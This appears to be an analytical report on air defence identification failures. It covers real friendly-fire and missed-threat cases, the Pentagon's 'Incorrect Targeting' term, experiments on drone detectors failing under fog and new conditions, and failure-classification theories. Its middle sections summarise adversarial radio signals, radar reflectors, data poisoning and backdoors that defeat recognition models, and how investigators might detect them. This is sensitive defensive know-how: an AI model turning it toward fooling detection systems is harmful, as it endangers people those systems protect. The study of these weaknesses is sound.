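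Physical evidence supports the same conclusion. One F-15E fell with its tail burning and both vertical stabilisers missing. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six aviators suggested a heat-seeking missile with a fairly small warhead, fired from behind. A video that appears to show a short-range missile hitting an F-15E is also consistent with this, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) notes that nobody has authenticated it.

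No official finding has settled the question. Air Data News noted that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry had publicly identified the aircraft or the weapon. The list of losses in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) includes events from September, but for this incident it records only that CENTCOM reported three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire. Multiple news articles naming the F/A-18 add little certainty if they rest on the same few sources.

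If the reports are right, this is still an air defence case, because Kuwaiti fighters were in the air to intercept Iranian attacks. But a visual-range attack would make the misidentification harder to explain. The former pilot said the normal procedure is to send an IFF query and, if no friendly reply comes, to check visually. A visual check should have saved even an F-15E with its transponder off, because it does not look like an Iranian aircraft.

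It is unclear whether the F-15Es had IFF switched on. There is also no public finding on what ground controllers told the Kuwaiti pilot, whether the two countries' data links were working, or why the error apparently happened three times. Iranian drones were in Kuwaiti airspace, and one had killed six US soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. That might explain a readiness to fire, but not why the pilot chose those three aircraft. Kuwait later announced "joint technical measures" but did not describe them, so the announcement is too vague to count as evidence of a technical fault.

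### What "unknown" meant to each crew

The crews at Tower 22 and on the Gettysburg both began with objects they had not identified, and both relied on their expectations in place of the missing evidence. Tower 22 had largely escaped the attacks on other US bases, and its crew did nothing about the object. The crew of the Gettysburg, which had been defending against missiles that night, fired.

Both crews needed better information. A single rule for unknown objects would have helped one crew and misled the other, because a rule that reduces missed threats also makes wrongful engagements more likely.

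The incidents also differed in where the missing information was lost. A failure lies between systems if each system could pass its own test and the information would still not get through.

| Case | Inside one system or crew | Between systems or units |
|---|---|---|
| Tower 22 | Radars that did not classify drones; a watch team that did not examine the object | None established, since the intelligence warning arrived |
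| Gettysburg | Reduced coverage from the ship's radar; trouble with the E-2D's radar | Link 16 losses; IFF replies not matched to shared tracks; flight plans and fault reports that did not reach the people who needed them; calls to stop firing that went unheard or ignored |
| Kuwait | Not publicly established | Not publicly established |

The Gettysburg's failures were therefore mostly failures of communication, some of them between people. A new radar would not have helped the crew know that jets were still returning. Repairing Link 16 might have, but only if the crew had also known when to distrust it. Weak connections between Patriot batteries and other units caused a similar problem in 2003, and two decades of better networks had not removed it.

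More connections also create more places where identity information can be lost. A crew with only one radar knows that its information is limited, but a crew that normally receives tracks from a whole fleet may take a lack of friendly reports to mean that there are no friendly aircraft, as the Gettysburg's crew seem to have done.

### From "friendly fire" to "Incorrect Targeting"

On 6 December 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the new term would refer to "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". His reason was that there is nothing friendly about such fire and that troops deserve accurate terminology (Cunningham, 2026, *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz*).

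The announcement followed the loss of the F-16 two days earlier, which CENTCOM's preliminary assessment attributed to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft. An anonymous official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) noted that it was still unclear whether they had hit it. Nobody has reported that a ship or missile battery fired, so the case is not an air defence failure like the Gettysburg's.

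Parnell has a point about the old term, "friendly fire", which many people find callous. But it makes clear that the shooter and the victim were on the same side, and it leaves the reason open. Abraham's list of possible reasons includes mistaken identification, communication failures, inaccurate information and errors of judgement. "Incorrect Targeting" sounds like an explanation because it suggests that someone selected the wrong target.

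Parnell, however, defines "Incorrect Targeting" as friendly units engaging US or allied forces, so the term is only a new name for the event. By that definition, CENTCOM's statement that the F-16 pilot ejected because of "Incorrect Targeting" means only that another US aircraft attacked the jet. The reason for the attack is still under investigation, but a reader who takes the phrase literally will think CENTCOM has already found part of the cause.

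The literal meaning fits the Gettysburg quite well, since the crew chose the wrong targets and the missiles went where the crew sent them. But it draws attention to the captain's decision and away from the IFF software, the data links and the lack of joint training. The literal meaning fits less well in the 2003 case, when a Patriot destroyed a Navy jet. If Hawley's reconstruction is right, the system fired at a false track, and the interceptor found the jet by itself.

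The new term also covers only some identification failures. Like "friendly fire", it leaves out missed threats, such as the drone at Tower 22, and airliners, such as Flight 655, because their passengers are neither US nor allied forces. Incorrect Targeting may also exclude the third Super Hornet, because the Gettysburg's crew targeted it by mistake but never fired at it.

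## Tests of recognition models on unfamiliar and manipulated data

No public investigation has traced an air defence accident to machine learning, so the evidence on how learned models fail comes from experiments. Most of these use small drones and birds, which researchers can film and record themselves. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), a study of radar jamming, notes that armed forces keep recordings of real radar engagements secret, and it used simulated signals instead. The experiments show ways a model can fail, but they do not give a failure rate for any system in service.

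### How a model learns a label

Many recognition models take images as input. Cameras and infrared sensors produce these directly. Software turns microphone recordings into images by plotting how loud each pitch is over time. It can do the same with radar echoes by plotting how an object's moving parts shift the echo's frequency. A drone's fast rotors produce a different pattern from a bird's slow wingbeats.

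People label thousands of such pictures "drone", "bird" or "background". The model, typically a neural network, uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute a score for each label. During training, a program compares the scores with the correct label and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for many examples. Nobody specifies which features the model should use, so if most of the drone recordings come from one windy site, it may use the sound of the wind to identify drones.

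Engineers test the model on examples they held back from training. The score estimates how well the model will do on data from the same source, which has a probability distribution

$P(x, y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$

where *x* is the sensor data and *y* is the true label. *P(y)* describes how common each kind of object is, and *P(x | y)* describes how each kind appears to the sensor. Distribution shift is a change in either. Moving a detector from a test range to an airport with many birds changes *P(y)*, while fog changes *P(x | y)*. More test examples from the range make the score more precise, but only for the range.

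Scores vary a lot even between public collections of drone footage. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection methods, lists one type of camera detector that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one collection, 0.68 on another and 0.50 on a third.

A score can also be too high because the test examples are nearly copies of the training examples. Neighbouring frames of a video look almost the same, so a model can do well by memorising the frames it was trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model to find drones in camera images. They scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing drones, raising false alarms or marking the wrong part of the picture. The model scored 0.698 on clips from the same videos as its training clips, but 0.567 on clips from other videos.

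The same problem may affect a radar study in *AirGuard* (Luo, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which reports an average accuracy of 99.4 percent in telling drones from birds. Its 237,600 samples come from only 3,600 simulated flights, each repeated with different random noise. Luo and colleagues say they drew their training and test sets from all the samples, but do not mention keeping copies of the same flight together. If copies of the same flight were in both sets, part of the score reflects the model's memorisation of flights from training.

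### New seasons, fog and an unfamiliar aircraft

Both studies also tested their models under changed conditions. *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios* (Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov, 2026) and *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) did the same for models that detect drones by sound. The table gives the share of drone examples that each model detected.

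| Study | Data | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vilhurin and colleagues | Front-line microphones in Ukraine | New season and locations | 93.7% | 59.9% |
| Levy Birkental and colleagues | Camera footage | Synthetic fog, third-lightest of ten levels | 91.9% | 38.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulated radar echoes | An electric passenger aircraft left out of training | 99.9% | 4.5% |
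| Reuter and colleagues | Microphone recordings | New microphones and sites, and some new drones | 92.0% | 78.3% |

The Ukrainian study is the closest to real air defence. Its 9-second clips come from Zvook, a Ukrainian organisation that detects aircraft by sound, where the three researchers work. The training clips of small drones came from field tests away from combat. The first set of results covers winter recordings from field tests and combat zones, and the second covers spring recordings from combat zones only.

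Zvook's own model missed about 1,020 of the 2,545 drone clips from spring. At its winter miss rate, it would have missed about 160. A passing drone can fill several clips, so these figures do not measure how many drones went undetected.

Vilhurin and colleagues found signs that the background had changed more than the drones. They used a baseline model's internal representations to find the ten clips most similar to each clip. For background clips, nearly 99 percent of these matches came from the same season, compared with about 75 percent for drone clips. But the locations changed along with the season, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of spring from that of a new location.

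Choosing a model by its winter score alone would also have meant rejecting a change that greatly improved its spring score. When the researchers mixed recorded noise into the training clips, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed drones and false alarms, fell from 96.2 to 83.2 percent on the winter data but rose from 59.7 to 75.6 percent on the spring data.

In the fog study, the detection score fell from 0.567 in clear weather to 0.373 in the lightest fog, 0.066 at the sixth level and 0.022 at the tenth. A test that compared only clear weather with thick fog would not show how little fog makes the detector unreliable.

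The exact figures depend on how the researchers made the fog. Their software puts the thickest fog in the centre of the picture, where the camera operators kept the drone. With evenly spread fog, the score at the tenth level was 0.114, a fall of 80 percent instead of 96. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) used a different fog formula and newer detectors but found the same kind of failure, mostly missed drones and few extra false alarms.

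Some changes to an image reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. In *Deep Learning Based Multi-Level Classification for Aviation Safety* (2026), dimming pictures of birds from 90 to 30 percent brightness reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 94.2 percent for medium-sized birds and from 91.4 to 88.6 percent for small ones. A change that looks large to a person may have little effect on a model's accuracy, so engineers need to test each change.

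Luo and colleagues trained one version of their model on two four-rotor drones and two species of bird. It recognised a third four-rotor drone 99.6 percent of the time and a six-rotor drone 66.8 percent of the time. It recognised an eight-rotor passenger aircraft only 4.5 percent of the time, the largest failure in the table, and called it a bird in all other cases.

Reuter and colleagues paid closer attention to false alarms than the others did. They set their threshold so that 1 percent of one-second background clips from familiar sites triggered an alarm, and kept that threshold for the unfamiliar recordings. At that rate, a detector that checks every second would raise 36 false alarms an hour on a quiet day. A crew would probably want several alarms in a row before acting, which takes time.

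### Why confidence can stay high

The radar model has only two labels, and it turns its scores for them, *a* for drone and *b* for bird, into confidence with a formula called softmax:

$p_{\text{drone}} = \dfrac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}}$

The two confidences always add up to 100 percent, so the model cannot output "neither". If an unfamiliar aircraft scores 1 for drone and 5 for bird, the model assigns 98 percent confidence to bird. If the same features are twice as strong in its echo and the scores double to 2 and 10, the confidence rises to 99.97 percent. The formula compares the two labels' scores and does not measure how closely the object resembles anything in the training data.

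Luo and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results do not show how confident the model was about the passenger aircraft. But when a model has only two labels, its confidence in the one it chooses is at least 50 percent, however strange the object. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, describes a general limit, which is that models cannot reliably detect when data lie outside the range of their training data.

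Confidence can also mislead when every object is familiar. Half of the simulated flights in the radar study are drones. Suppose that in such a mixture, 95 percent of the objects the model labels "drone" with 95 percent confidence are drones. The evidence behind that label then multiplies the odds that an object is a drone by 19. If only one object in 100 near an airfield is a drone, the odds after the label are 19 to 99. The chance that the object is a drone is then about 16 percent, although the model still reports 95 percent.

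Fog had the opposite effect on the camera model. From about the fifth fog level, the model made no correct detections with high confidence. A detector normally discards anything below its confidence threshold, so the crew would see an empty sky, with no low score to warn them.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion piece by a defence analyst, suggests showing crews an error margin beside each confidence score and warning them when a model is working outside its training data. The warning would be more useful but is harder to implement. The error margin in the article's example comes from the training data, so it would not cover an aircraft missing from those data.

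### Four kinds of deliberate manipulation

An opponent can cause the same errors on purpose. The attacks differ in what the attacker changes.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Example | Could it defeat hand-written rules too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the sensor | The signal or scene that the sensor measures | A decoy looks like a missile, or jamming hides one | Yes |
| Adversarial input | Details that a particular kind of model misreads | An added signal makes a detector miss a drone that other methods could still find | Rarely |
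| Poisoning | The examples or labels used in training | An insider relabels hostile tracks as friendly | No, unless it also misleads the engineers who write the rules |
| Network intrusion | Software, messages or stored results | An intruder changes a correct "hostile" label to "friendly" | Yes |

Deceiving a sensor and fooling a model can be hard to tell apart, because an attacker may do either by transmitting a signal. One test is whether another method could find the object in the same recording. No method can if jamming has buried the object's signal in noise, but if the signal is still clear and only the learned model misses it, the attack exploits the model.

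An enemy can sometimes poison training data without access to a computer. In the students' drone scenario, it could fly harmless swarms for the defenders to record. A backdoor is a type of poisoning that makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The National Academies warn that testers cannot try every possible trigger and that attackers can leave the labels on poisoned examples correct, which makes the tampering harder to find.

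The same report cautions against concentrating on exotic attacks, because ordinary weaknesses in software and networks are often the greater danger. Much published research also assumes that the attacker has unrestricted access to the model, which is unlikely with a well-protected military system. But an attacker may be able to develop an attack on a similar model and use it against the protected one.

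### An attack over the air and one in simulation

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker needs to know. The detectors they studied find drones by the radio signals the drones transmit. The attack adds a signal designed to make a detector miss one type of drone while still finding others.

They first added the signal digitally to recordings. The table gives the range of scores for the targeted drone across five detectors, where 1 is perfect.

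| Condition | Detection score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90–0.98 |
| Random noise | 0.90–0.98 |
| Attacker has full access to the detector | 0.00–0.08 |
| Attacker knows the design and trains a substitute on other data | 0.35–0.62 |
| Attacker trains substitutes for all five designs | 0.23–0.54 |
| Attacker trains substitutes for every design except the one under attack | 0.33–0.64 |

Even without knowing the design, the attacker removed much of the detector's ability. But the substitutes had an advantage because they were trained on data from the same recording sessions as the real detectors. An enemy would have to collect similar recordings independently.

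Gazit and colleagues then transmitted the signal over the air, using the version developed on substitutes for all five designs. Without the attack, the detectors missed between 0.2 and 9.6 percent of the targeted drone's signals. With it, they missed at least 99 percent in 11 of 15 combinations of detector and distance, and between 71.5 and 90.7 percent in the other four.

The physical results look worse than the digital ones partly because the digital score gives some credit for weak detections, while the physical test counted a signal as missed if the detector's confidence was below 0.4.

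The over-the-air test took place in an office, with idle drones 3 to 7 metres from the antenna, so it provides little evidence about a drone approaching from several kilometres away. The published physical results cover only one drone model. In the digital test, the attack worked much less well on another drone model, whose detection score stayed at about 0.9 on two of the five detectors.

In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) tested whether metal reflectors placed on and around a ground vehicle could make a model misidentify it in airborne radar images. The targets differ from those in air defence, but the recognition method is similar. In the main test, the attacker had full access to the model but did not know the direction from which the radar image would be taken.

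The model labelled 99.6 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly. The attack overturned an average of 69.1 percent of those correct labels, which would leave an accuracy of roughly 31 percent. Reflectors in random positions overturned only 7.4 percent. When the attacker knew the exact viewing direction, the attack overturned up to 99.2 percent.

The attack was tested only in simulation, using software that left out radar shadows and some of the reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on such a radar. Their result is good evidence that the model has a weakness, but weaker evidence that an enemy could exploit it in the field.

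### The same wrong label from an accident or an attack

Suppose a radar model labels an attacking drone "bird" and nobody fires. The crew would see the same label whether the drone was a new type missing from the training data, rain distorted the echo, an enemy transmitted a misleading signal or poisoned the training data months earlier, or an intruder changed the label on its way to the display.

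An analyst also cannot infer the cause from the size of the failure. The radar model in *AirGuard* missed the unfamiliar passenger aircraft more than 95 percent of the time with no attacker involved, which is as bad as many of the results of the deliberate radio attack.

Physical evidence can also mislead investigators. Suppose they find reflectors around a vehicle that a model misidentified. Using the figures from *SAIPAS*, a wrong label is about nine times as likely with a deliberate arrangement (69.1 percent) as with a random one (7.4 percent). But if only one such arrangement in 100 is deliberate, the chance that this one is an attack is

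$\dfrac{0.01 \times 0.691}{0.01 \times 0.691 + 0.99 \times 0.074} \approx 0.09$

or about 9 percent. The investigators would need other records to settle the question.

| Record | Would suggest an accident | Would suggest an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, before filtering | An object or weather unlike the training data | An added signal that causes the error when random noise of equal strength does not |
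| Data from other sensors at the same moment | The same rain or fog affecting several sensors | Interference aimed at one sensor in otherwise normal conditions |
| The model file, its settings and a digital fingerprint of the approved version | The files match | Someone has altered the file without authorisation |
| Training data, with the origin and editing history of each example | No examples of this kind of object | Examples from an unknown source, or unexplained changes to labels |
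| Network and maintenance logs | A failed update or known fault | An unauthorised login or message |
| The model's output and what the display showed | The two match, or a known software fault explains the difference | Someone changed the label between the model and the display |

The most useful first step is to replay the raw data through an exact copy of the model. If the copy gives the same wrong label, the cause is probably in the data or the model. If it gives the correct label, investigators should look at the original computer, the network and the display.

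They can then replace any suspicious signal with random noise of the same strength. In the radio experiment, such noise had almost no effect on the detectors, so an error that disappears in this test would suggest an attack. It would not prove one, because another radar or a faulty transmitter can accidentally produce a regular signal. Trying a different model provides limited evidence, because the radio attack worked against several designs.

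*Algorithmic Fratricide* proposes that defence contracts require tamper-proof logs of sensor and model inputs. This is a good proposal, but raw data take up a lot of space. The receiver in the radio experiment took 122.88 million samples a second, which at four bytes a sample would fill about 1.8 terabytes an hour.

A system could instead keep the last ten minutes of data, about 295 gigabytes, and save it permanently whenever a weapon fires, which would preserve the evidence of a wrongful engagement. No weapon fires at a missed threat, so the system would also need to save the data after an explosion or when a crew member presses a button.

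Even complete records would leave some cases unclear. An enemy can wait for fog, or send a drone that the defenders have never recorded, without tampering with anything. In the logs, this would look like ordinary distribution shift, and only intelligence about the enemy's plans could show that it was deliberate.

The National Academies' term "AI corruption" covers both deliberate causes, such as hacking, and unintentional ones, such as fog. This broad term suits engineers restoring a system's performance, since either kind of cause can produce the same loss. It is less suitable for investigators, who have to find out whether anyone caused the failure on purpose.

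### What the defences achieve

More varied training data is the defence with the best measured results. When Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their camera model on a mixture of clear and foggy pictures, its score at the fifth fog level rose from 0.088 to 0.408, but its score in clear weather fell from 0.567 to 0.515. In the thickest fog it still scored only 0.093. The researchers used the same formula to make the training and test fog, so the benefit in real fog may be smaller.

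Both acoustic studies recovered some of the lost performance. On the spring recordings from Ukraine, the best combination of models detected 73.9 percent of drone clips and 92.7 percent of its alarms were correct, compared with 59.9 and 81.6 percent for Zvook's model. Reuter and colleagues first trained their model to recognise everyday sounds, which raised detection on unfamiliar recordings from 70.1 to 78.3 percent. Adding simulated microphones, background noise and other variations raised it to 82.5 percent.

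Adding training examples of one object can make a model worse at recognising another. When Luo and colleagues used a wider training set that included a passenger aircraft, the model recognised that aircraft 99.7 percent of the time. But its accuracy on the DJI Avata, a small drone absent from both the narrower and wider sets, fell from 99.6 to 88.4 percent. A developer who retested the model only on the passenger aircraft would have missed this drop.

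Another approach is to clean up the picture before the model processes it. *A Task-Driven Evaluation* found that fog-removal software helped a detector trained on clear pictures, especially in moderate and severe fog, but did not restore its clear-weather performance.

Combining sensors can help where one sensor provides too little detail. Raghavan, Rao and Selvi (2026) studied *AVID*, a collection of paired camera and infrared footage in which about two-thirds of the birds and drones are only 8 to 16 pixels across. For targets of 12 to 16 pixels, they used a simple statistical model to calculate an upper limit on the error in separating birds from drones. The limit was 14.8 percent for the camera, 19.8 percent for infrared and 4.6 percent for both together. These figures describe how much the two classes overlap and are not the error rates of a working detector.

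The camera and infrared pictures must also line up. In about one in six of the pairs that Raghavan and colleagues could measure, the shift between the two pictures was larger than the target. Software that assumed perfect alignment could combine a drone in one picture with empty sky in the other.

A system that combines sensors must also determine how much to rely on each one. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) points out that in some existing systems a degraded sensor keeps its full influence on the result. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) describes a method that gives conflicting evidence less weight. This should help when fog makes a camera's output uncertain. It may not help if an attack makes one sensor give a wrong result with high confidence, because disagreement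 alone does not show which sensor is right.

Developers can also train a model on examples of attacks. According to the National Academies, this protects against known attacks but not new ones, and it often reduces performance on ordinary data. Gazit and colleagues recommend this training for radio detectors but did not measure its effect.

In the radio experiment, keeping the model secret preserved part of the detectors' performance, but every detector still fell well below its normal level. The detection score under attack was at most 0.08 when the attacker had full access, and between 0.33 and 0.64 when the attacker had no substitute model of the same design. Access controls also make it harder to poison stored data or change the software, but they cannot stop an enemy from altering what the sensor picks up.

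A separate program can monitor the model and intervene when its output breaks a preset limit. If the model labels something moving at 300 metres a second as a bird, a speed rule would catch the error, whether it came from an attack or from poor training data. The same rule would not catch the error if the model labelled a small drone flying at 15 metres a second as a bird, because many birds fly that fast.

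## What the cases show about the categories

The table lists the real cases alongside the experiments and the scenarios that Naval Postgraduate School students invented. None of the real cases is known to have involved machine learning. The table leaves out mistakes that did not affect the outcome, such as the wrong button presses on the Vincennes.

| Case | Evidence | Functions that failed | Causes | Error |
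|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Accident | Sense, communicate | Human-interface, operational | Wrongful engagement |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Wartime failure | Sense, communicate | Operational | Missed threat |
| Patriot's claimed kills, 1991 | Wartime records | Kill assessment | Operational, human-interface | Misses counted as kills |
| Tornado, 2003 | Accident | Sense, communicate, engage | Operational, human-interface | Wrongful engagement |
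| F/A-18, 2003 | Accident | Sense, engage | Operational, human-interface | Wrongful engagement |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Accident | Sense, communicate, engage, kill assessment | Operational, human-interface | Wrongful engagement |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Wartime failure | Sense, engage | Operational, human-interface, possibly adversarial | Missed threat |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Accident | Sense, communicate, engage | Operational, human-interface | Wrongful engagement |
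| Kuwait, 2026 | Accident | Not established | Not established | Wrongful engagement |
| Detectors facing fog, new sites or new aircraft | Experiments | Sense | Machine-learning | Mostly missed threats |
| Radio signals and reflectors that fool a model | Experiments | Sense | Adversarial, machine-learning | Missed threat or wrong label |
| Good and bad advice on identifying aircraft | Experiments | Sense | Human-interface | Either |
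| The students' three scenarios | Invented | Communicate | All four | Mostly missed threats |

### Which causes and functions recur

Seven of the eight real cases with published findings cannot be classified under a single cause. Dhahran fits under one only because "operational" is broad enough to cover a software error, a warning with no time limit and a late delivery.

The "operational" category is too broad to tell the cases apart, because it applies to all eight. "Human-interface" is nearly as broad and applies to seven. The definition of an operational failure already covers equipment, links between systems, and procedures. Coding these three separately would at least distinguish the Gettysburg's faulty data links from the breach of firing procedure in the case of Flight 752.

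Sensing failed in seven of the eight cases, partly because the sense function includes identification, and a crew that fires on a friendly aircraft has nearly always misidentified something first. Communication and engagement each failed in five cases. Kill assessment appears in two, though in one of them, Flight 752, the operator was right that the target was still flying.

The next table shows the best evidence for each combination of function and cause.

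| | Operational | Human-interface | Machine-learning | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Real cases | Real cases | Experiments | Experiments, and possibly Tower 22 |
| Communicate | Real cases | Real cases | Invented | Invented |
| Engage | Real cases | Real cases | Invented | Invented |
| Kill assessment | Real cases | 1991 only, and doubtful | Invented | Not in the students' list of concerns |

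The right half of the table has little evidence behind it outside the top row. Researchers have tested whether models recognise drones, but the only evidence that a learned model might choose the wrong interceptor or mistake a miss for a kill is the students' lists. Engineers should still plan for those failures, even though they have no case to cite.

### Why the table gives no rates

Six of the nine real cases are wrongful engagements and two are missed threats. These counts don't show how common each failure is, because wrongful engagements are more likely to be made public. Governments come under pressure to explain the deaths of airline passengers or allied pilots, whereas a drone that gets through a defence is often one of many attacks in a war, and an account of how it got through would help the enemy.

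Suppose a force has 20 wrongful engagements and 80 missed threats, and publishes accounts of 15 of the wrongful engagements and 5 of the missed threats. Wrongful engagements would make up 75 percent of the published cases but only 20 percent of the failures. Outsiders could not correct for this without knowing how many cases the force had kept secret.

Rates also need a denominator, such as the number of aircraft that crews identified correctly. The 2003 Patriot figures are unusual because they include the number of friendly sorties. Most of the other cases have no public count of the engagements that went well.

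Databases of civilian AI incidents have the same weakness on a larger scale. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 public reports of AI incidents involving children, and acknowledge that such reports are a selective sample. Adding more reports chosen by the same newspapers would not remove the bias.

### Four theories that reject a simple list of causes

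Some safety researchers think sorting failures by cause is misguided. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, calls the search for a root cause a seduction. The search gives investigators an illusion of control, and they fix symptoms while the process that produced them continues. Four theories offer alternatives to looking for a root cause.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed **normal accident theory** after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) summarises the theory before criticising it. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone has time to understand it. He also argued that backup devices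 can make matters worse by adding complexity.

The theory predicts that accidents will continue even with good crews and sound equipment, and that safeguards will cause some of them. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this closely, since a safeguard that commanders had added days earlier turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Dhahran fits badly, because the Army understood the fault and had already written the correction.

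Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow's high-risk group includes nuclear weapons and airliners, which have had very few accidents relative to their numbers. Perrow conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was from how often it had accidents. If so, his explanation of accidents is partly circular.

High-reliability theory is based on organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents, such as air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* describes them as having different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods. They also look hard for small failures and defer to whoever knows most about the problem. The theory predicts that two organisations with similar equipment will have different safety records. The contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews is the sort of evidence needed to test this,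 but there are too few accidents to compare their records.

Researchers often cite the fact that the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can stop a landing. Leveson and colleagues reply that this works because stopping a landing is almost always safe. Air defence has no equivalent safe action, since a junior operator who stops a shot may save an airliner or let a missile through. An operator who fires without permission, as Iran says happened with Flight 752, may be acting on far too little information. Researchers also chose to study carriers and similar organisations because of their good records, which makes it hard to know whether the practices they observed caused the success.

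In *Machine Failing*, Ding proposes **software-lifecycle theory**. Military software often follows a "waterfall" process, in which engineers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Crews first use it near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays, hazards that go undiscovered because developers do not know how crews will use the system, and known hazards that go unfixed.

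So we should expect accidents to come from problems that somebody could have predicted years earlier. Matt Jaffe, the engineer who wanted a climb indicator on Aegis, recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements and then came back for a single meeting of a few hours. By contrast, Ding describes flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed a series of faults within 12 hours.

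That contrast is suggestive, but it rests on one mission, and the software scheduled transport aircraft instead of firing missiles. A fair test would also need to include waterfall systems that have had no accidents. The theory adds little to the explanation of Flight 752, where the known errors were in setting up and using the launcher. Ding also accepts that the false tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown are closer to what Perrow's theory predicts.

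The systems approach of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer, treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the situation and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. Even if no part breaks, accidents can happen when the model is wrong, when nobody enforces a safety rule, or when two controllers each rely on the other to act. The Mars Polar Lander crashed because its software mistook a normal vibration signal from the opening legs for touchdown and shut off the engines.

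*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis supervised by Leveson, applied this approach to the Tornado shootdown. McCarthy worked up the chain of command, asking which control was missing at each level. The air wing checked only one IFF mode on the ground. A British missile unit normally checked each aircraft's IFF just after take-off, but it did not report the Tornado or a fault. The procedures for approaching the airbase did not allow for the Patriot's position.

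The analysis shows more clearly than a list how the failures fitted together. The battalion may have let the battery operate alone because it expected IFF to identify friendly aircraft, while the air wing thought its ground check was enough to ensure that IFF worked. McCarthy also noticed that a ground crew that loads the wrong codes and tests them against the same codes will find nothing wrong. But McCarthy worked from the published inquiries, and some of the beliefs attributed to commanders are guesses.

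Applied to the F/A-18 shootdown, the theories lead to different repairs.

| Theory | Explanation | First remedy to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accident | A false track, an automatic mode and a new safeguard combined in a way nobody foresaw | Loosen the connection between preparing a launcher and firing it |
| High-reliability | The director misunderstood or forgot which mode the batteries were in | More experienced crews who check one another |
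| Software-lifecycle | Developers found out too late whether crews could manage the automatic mode | Involve crews while engineers can still change the design |
| Systems approach | The director's picture of the batteries was wrong and nothing corrected it | Display the mode clearly and require a separate command to fire |

All four explanations could be true at once, and none makes categories unnecessary. Testing Perrow's theory requires counting accidents by type of system, as Leveson and colleagues do when they argue against it. Comparing Patriot with Aegis requires using the same labels for both. A technician repairing the IFF equipment also needs a more specific label than "inadequate control" to find the fault.

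The systems approach has its own categories. Leveson and colleagues write that control flaws "can be classified", and Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section headed "A General Classification of Accident Causes". McCarthy's thesis sorts the findings at each level under headings such as failures, context and flawed beliefs. The disagreement is over which categories to use and how far back to apply them.

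The critics are right, though, that coding the F/A-18 case as "sense, operational" and "engage, human-interface" omits the fact that a safeguard changed what an order meant. A useful record has to keep the links in sequence and include decisions made before the engagement began.

### Would two investigators choose the same code?

Nobody appears to have measured this for air defence failures. The closest evidence comes from military aviation, where the Pentagon classifies human factors in accidents using a scheme called DOD-HFACS. Its 147 detailed codes range from checklist errors to poor oversight by leaders.

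O'Connor (2008), in *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, had 123 US naval aviators use the scheme on one of two real accidents. They were training as safety officers and had two hours of practice with it. For a yes-or-no choice, the agreement score is roughly

$r \approx 1 - 4p(1-p)$

where *p* is the share of people who selected a code. The score is 0 if they split evenly and 1 if they all agree. O'Connor treated 0.6 as substantial agreement, which takes about 89 percent of people giving the same answer.

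Across the two accidents, at least half the aviators selected the same code 17 times, but none of those codes reached an agreement level of 0.6. Agreement was much better on which codes did not apply, with 72 percent of the rejected codes reaching 0.6 in one accident and 88 percent in the other. This is partly to be expected, because most of the 147 codes are irrelevant to any particular accident.

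The aviators' answers also differed from the reference answers that two psychologists had agreed on. The psychologists picked 47 codes across the two accidents, and the aviators agreed with them significantly more often than chance on only 15 of those codes.

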